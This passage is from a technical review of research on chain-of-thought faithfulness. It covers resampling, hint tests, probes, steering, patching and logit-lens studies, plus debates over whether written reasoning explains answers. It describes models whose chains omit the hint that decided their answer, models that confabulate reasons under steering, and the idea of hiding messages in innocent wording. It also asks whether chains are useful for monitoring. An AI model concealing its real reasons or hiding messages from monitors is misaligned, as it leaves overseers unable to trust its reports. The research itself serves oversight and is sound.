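The researchers also tested two other prompts and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At most steps in these tests, the model followed the edit either almost always or almost never. The layer pattern also appeared for GPT-OSS-20B at one step under another prompt. So the side effect occurs with more than one template, but how often the model follows the edit depends heavily on the set-up.

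The task was also easy, and a model may follow edits more often on harder problems. Kang and colleagues expect side effects on those problems too, because each individual step is still easy to check.

### Designing a test with fewer side effects

Resampling is the safest way to change a chain when the model can produce the required text itself. To study a mistake, the experimenter keeps the prefix, samples the next step from the model many times, and compares what follows the wrong steps with what follows the right ones. Both groups share everything up to that step, so the comparison doesn't mix easy problems with hard ones.

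Sampling a wrong step from the model works only if the mistake is common enough. If the model gets a step wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 samples will give about 20 wrong versions. If it writes "12 × 8 = 98" only once in a million runs, sampling won't produce that mistake in practice, and the experimenter has to edit the reasoning instead.

Resampling every sentence also takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues' chains averaged 4,208 tokens. If 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences run for about half that length on average, resampling a single chain generates about 30 million new tokens. Measuring only a few selected sentences takes far less compute.

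When an edit is unavoidable, matching the tested model's style makes it less conspicuous. Wang and colleagues gave five examples of the tested model's own replies to the model that wrote their inserted text. Opus 4.5 then flagged 6% of altered thinking passages, down from 34%. Resistance fell less, as one would expect if resistance depends mainly on content.

The edit should also be consistent with the rest of the prefix. If the number appears earlier, the experimenter should change every copy, or report separate results for changing one copy and changing all of them. The difference between 21.1% and 100% in the addition experiment shows how much this choice can matter. The question will still contradict the edit, but changing the question too would give the model a different problem.

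Finally, every test needs runs from the unedited prefix as a control. A third group, with a correct prefix reworded in the style of the edit, separates the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of the mistake. Here is an invented result:

| Prefix | Success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, unedited | 84% | |
| Same steps, reworded | 77% | −7 points |
| Reworded, with one wrong number | 62% | −15 points |

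About a third of the 22-point drop came from the new wording. Without the middle row, the experimenter would conclude that the wrong number caused all of it.

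## What the test cannot show about reasoning inside the model

Even a forced-decoding test with no side effects would measure only how the answer depends on the written reasoning. It can't reveal an unwritten cause that shaped the reasoning, or show when the model settled on its answer. Researchers have studied these questions by moving written reasoning between prompts, reading the model's internal states and changing those states. These methods provide evidence that forced decoding can't, but they can also mislead.

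### A hint that the chain never mentions

Macar and colleagues used forced decoding to study chains that leave out the real reason for an answer. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each 100 times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and 100 times without one. The hinted answer was always wrong. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

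The researchers then cut the chain of thought after every sentence, placed each prefix after the question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the prefix grew. The rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

A forced-decoding test would correctly find that these chains affect the answer, but a reader would not learn from them why the model chose B. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

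The rising curve alone doesn't show how much the hint contributed, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. A model that answers B 20% of the time without a hint also writes chains that lead to B, and moving one of those to a new run would produce a rising curve too. A fairer measure takes random samples of chains written with and without the hint, cuts them before they state an answer, and continues both from the plain question:

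effect through the text = share of hinted answers after chains written with the hint − share after chains written without it.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 30% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. If the moved chains lead to that answer 46% of the time, the text before the cut accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points that the hint added. The other four come from the hint's influence after the cut.

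Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, and varied only the name on the résumé. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Changing the name changed which considerations the model raised, and this helps explain why its decisions differed. A forced-decoding test on the sentence about overqualification would detect that sentence's effect on the decision but miss the influence of the name.

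Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought that omits a hint is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it may only be incomplete, because any short account of a model's computation leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. That is a fair objection to using the hint test alone. But if the hint decided the answer, a chain that omits it leaves out what a reader most needs to know.

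### Answers that probes can read before the chain

An answer can also be predictable before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sports. For each task, the researchers averaged the internal states at the last token before the chain, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages gave the probe its direction:

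*w* = average state before "yes" − average state before "no".

A new question's score was how closely its state pointed along *w*. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gain is an average over the five models, and the other columns give the range across them.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from the chain | Probe AUC | Answers changed when dots replaced the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
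|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | +9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | +9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted answers almost perfectly on the two tasks where the chain barely helped, and least well on logic, where the models had more to work out. On sports, the chain raised accuracy by about nine points even though the probes already predicted most answers. The chain can therefore be useful even when an answer can be predicted early.

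An answer that a probe can predict before the chain is written can still change. On anachronisms, the probes were nearly perfect, but a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe these answers as formed before the chain but still possible to override. On this task, a forced-decoding test with damaged chains would show strong causal use of the chain, while a test that only removed the chain would show almost none.

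The results with dots may understate how much the models needed their chains. On logic, the chain raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72% to 83%. So at least one in eight of its correct answers must have depended on the chain, yet replacing 50 correct chains with dots changed no answers. A likely reason, noted by Cox and colleagues, is that the prompts with dots still contained worked examples with full reasoning, while the direct-answer prompts did not.

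### What steering does to the answer and the chain

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the model's state at every token it generated:

new state = old state + α × *w*.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The control was an equally strong push in random directions at right angles to *w*. In all five models, steering along *w* changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the control did, and the difference was clearest in the two largest.

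The chains of thought often changed too. When asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi and basketball was plausible, a steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible, which the researchers call confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected a statement saying so.

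In a sample of 200 chains, a second language model classified 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. More than half were therefore simply bad reasoning, which may reflect damage from strong steering.

Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows that the chain didn't contribute to the change in the answer. However, they also steered the tokens that stated the answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a decision that the model had already made. An experimenter could use forced decoding to investigate further, by cutting the steered chain just before the answer and placing it in an unsteered run. If the model still gave the wrong answer, the text would be enough to cause the error. If it gave the right answer, the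 steering must have acted through something other than the text.

The method worked much less well on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted its answers with an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than the control on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. The weaker probe results are consistent with this, but steering could also have failed because the method doesn't suit the model.

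### Arithmetic that models work out as they write

Forcing a prefix rebuilds the model's internal states along with the text, so the test can't separate what the model wrote from what it had already worked out. In their addition experiment, Kang and colleagues used activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged but replaces selected states with states saved from a run on another problem.

In the pen problem, putting nine pens in each box would change the first step to "12 × 9 = 108" and the answer from 81 to 93. Suppose we copy the model's internal state for 108 over its state for 96. If the model then answers 93 although the text still shows 96, the answer depends on that state.

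In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) combined patching with probes and forced decoding. They tested nine models on problems of the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". For this example, the chain repeats the equations, gives B = 5, substitutes it into the first equation and reaches A = 6. They trained a separate probe for each variable at every layer and token position.

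Before the chain began, even the best probe identified A only 18% to 26% of the time, not much better than guessing among ten digits. During the chain, accuracy rose to at least 93%. For the intermediate value B, accuracy was already between 29% and 67% before the chain. The models had therefore often begun the first calculation but showed little sign of having finished the second.

For the patching test, Kudo and colleagues fixed all the text before a chosen number and let the model generate only that number. They replaced the model's internal states for one equation and four layers at a time with states from another problem. Changing states in the chain of thought, especially in the equations just before the answer, often made the model produce the other problem's answer, while changing states in the question had little effect.

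The template partly explains this pattern. The chain repeats every equation in the question, so the model can read the original numbers from the copies even after patching has changed the states in the question. The probes are better evidence that the answer wasn't ready before the chain.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the computation. Their evidence is strong for these problems, because the intermediate results become readable in the model's internal states around the time they appear in the text, and changing those states changes the answer. But these problems give the model little opportunity to use an unstated reason, unlike questions that include a hint or decisions about job candidates. The results also agree with those of Cox and colleagues on logic, where the probes were weakest. Whether the model reaches an answer before writing the chain depends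 heavily on how much work the question needs.

### Text that continues after the answer settles

Between these two cases, a model may settle on its answer partway through the chain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and written answers step by step in nine models. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to earlier internal states to see which word each state makes most likely. It counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 30%, and checked separately whether the answer had appeared in the text.

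Suppose a chain has ten steps, the internal signal passes 30% at step 4, and the text first states the answer at step 10. The two measures agree at steps 1 to 3, when neither shows the answer, and at step 10, when both do, so agreement is 40%. Across models and benchmarks, agreement averaged 61.9%. In 58% of the mismatches the detectors recorded, the internal signal barely changed while the model kept writing.

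This measure counts a model that settles on a wrong answer as uncommitted, because the lens detects only the correct one. On a true-or-false question, an undecided model could also pass the 30% threshold and count as committed. The results changed little with thresholds between 10% and 50%, but this doesn't solve either problem.

Li and colleagues supported their interpretation by replacing the text at steps where the signal had stopped changing. Final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. The stable signal and the small change in accuracy are together better evidence that the text was unnecessary than either result alone. But unnecessary steps can still be an accurate record of the earlier computation, or a useful check on it.

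### When a readable answer does not control the outcome

A probe may find an answer only because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* in November 2026, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. They used one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the model's final answer.

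The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer was 18% readable sixteen tokens before the model stated its conclusion and 86% readable one token before. A successful answer probe may therefore be detecting the next word rather than a settled decision.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a different kind of probe. The final answer was 63 points more readable than a simple baseline, while the next option to appear was only 23 points more readable. The answer was already 40 points above the baseline before the chain mentioned any option. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the model, task, probe and positions all changed between the experiments. Still, the results show that early answer signals can be real, and that each probe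 needs to be checked against the upcoming word.

The researchers also tried to find out whether the signals control the answer. In the puzzle experiment, they pushed the model's states in the direction that the probe associated with another candidate. As a check, they did this where the model was about to give its answer, but none of 400 answers changed. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether the signals cause the answer.

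A further experiment replaced the model's internal state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model named the second candidate next in 70% of runs, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is close to what one would expect, because the state before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. That could mean that the name had no bearing on the decision, or that the model recovered in the text that followed. Either way, the experiment did not show that an answer signal readable from the model's state controls the final answer.

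### Changing the text and changing the states

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changes to the text with changes inside the model, in one setting, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their October study had GPT-OSS-20B move through a text map with walls, a key and a locked door. They took the prompt from one decision, added reasoning from a different decision that had led to another move, and forced the model to choose immediately.

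They transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the other reasoning in 396 pairs. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move associated with the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move from that prompt. A single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct changed the forced move every time when the original move's probability was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

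Changing internal states was much less effective. The researchers changed the states of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning:

| Internal change | Model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Push towards a move | 3.6% |
| Equally strong push in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of each state | 0% |
| Replace the full states, at the most effective layer | 20.8% |

Okcu and colleagues chose this location because a probe could read the model's decisiveness there, meaning how strongly it favoured one move over the others. They conclude that information a probe can read doesn't necessarily control the action. That is right, but a state can indicate how decisive the model is without determining whether it goes left or right.

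The comparison also favours the text. Transplanting a prefix changes the states at every token and layer of the reasoning, while the internal changes affected at most 12 tokens and left the rest of the original reasoning in place, so the model could still use its earlier plan. Because of this imbalance, and because text acts through internal computation, the study doesn't show that text matters more than that computation.

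The text results also come from forced choices. The false claims that Zhou and colleagues inserted led to wrong answers when the model was forced to answer, but hardly ever when it could continue freely. A transplanted plan might likewise have less influence on an agent that can keep reasoning before it moves.

### A patching pilot with eight prompts

In February 2026, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to measure how much answers depend on chains. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on eight prompts. They replaced the internal states of the chain with states from a run without a chain, and measured how far this lowered the log-probability of a fixed answer. As a control, they patched the same number of random tokens outside the chain. Their score is

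score = max(0, chain drop − control drop) ÷ (chain drop + control drop).

If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching the control lowers it by 1, the score is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. If both lower it by 3, the score is zero, even though patching the chain has the same effect as before. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model bypassed the chain.

Four of the eight prompts, including both factual questions, scored zero. The highest score was 0.56, on a logic problem. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypassing the chain is the dominant pattern and attribute it to a "bypass circuit". But they didn't identify such a circuit, and averaging over layers hid some strong effects. One arithmetic problem averaged 0.08 but reached the maximum score of 1 in some layers.

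The answers measured in this pilot were also extremely unlikely under the model. Even the most probable had a log-probability of −12.3, or about one chance in 220,000, so the scores describe changes in the probability of text the model would almost never write. The method is worth testing on larger models with answers they actually give, but this pilot provides little evidence about how common bypassing is.

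### Must an explanation affect the answer?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that people shouldn't treat a chain of thought as an explanation without first checking that it affects the answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought presented the chains as a way to interpret a model. They require a faithful chain to reason correctly, influence the answer and disclose all the relevant causes. Their definition is stricter than this report's because it requires correct reasoning, whereas here a chain can faithfully record a mistake.

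Barez and colleagues would test causation by altering steps, by training another model to recognise chains that matter, or by patching internal states. They don't claim that passing such a test proves a chain faithful. A chain can influence the answer while leaving out another cause, and even patching doesn't guarantee that the text matches the computation. They still consider a causal chain better than one that doesn't affect the answer, because its steps contributed to it.

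The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist rejects the idea that an answer should depend only on the chain. nostalgebraist's *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) points out that such dependence isn't sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could hide a second message in the wording of an innocent argument. Nor is it necessary. As in the earlier case of a model that works out 81 before it writes its steps, the same internal reasoning could produce both the answer and an accurate account of it:

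```
written chain ◄─── internal reasoning ───► answer
```

To show why complete dependence may also be undesirable, nostalgebraist imagines a machine that takes over a person's voice. Asked which language people speak in Paris, the person hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then switches off, and the person can finish the sentence either with "French", which contradicts the earlier words, or with "Italian", which is false. A test that rewards dependence on the chain would count "Italian" as the better result.

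The two positions overlap more than you would expect from their titles. Under both, written reasoning can causally influence the answer without being faithful. The hint experiment strongly supports this, because the chains of thought affected the answer even after the hint was removed, yet none of them disclosed the hint.

They differ on whether a chain that doesn't affect the answer can still explain it. Lanham and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such a chain to be faithful, because the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. The steering experiment gives this caution some support, because models invented facts to justify the answers researchers had pushed them towards. But the experiment also fits nostalgebraist's diagram. Cox and colleagues think their probes found general concepts such as "plausible" or "impossible", and changing such a concept could alter both the chain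 and the answer. The experiment shows that fluent reasons can be false, but it doesn't show whether chains written without steering are usually false.

Nostalgebraist has the stronger case on whether a model's answer should depend on its written reasoning. In the anachronism task, models often abandoned a correct answer after reading a misleading chain of thought. They would score well on a test of causal use, but few people would want them to behave this way. Barez and colleagues propose that a claim is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. This criterion is too strict, because the answer may also stay the same when the model notices the false claim and corrects it.

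nostalgebraist also argues that long calculations have to pass through the written text. A model has a fixed number of layers, so when a problem needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform, it must write down intermediate results and read them again. The arithmetic study fits this argument, although a model could still write the results in a form that people misread. The argument also covers fewer problems as models get better at solving them without written working.

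A chain may not need to fully meet either standard to be useful for monitoring. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) concludes that chains might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A chain that omits some influences can still reveal a dangerous plan. Whether it does depends on which information is missing, and a forced-decoding test can't find a reason the model never wrote down.
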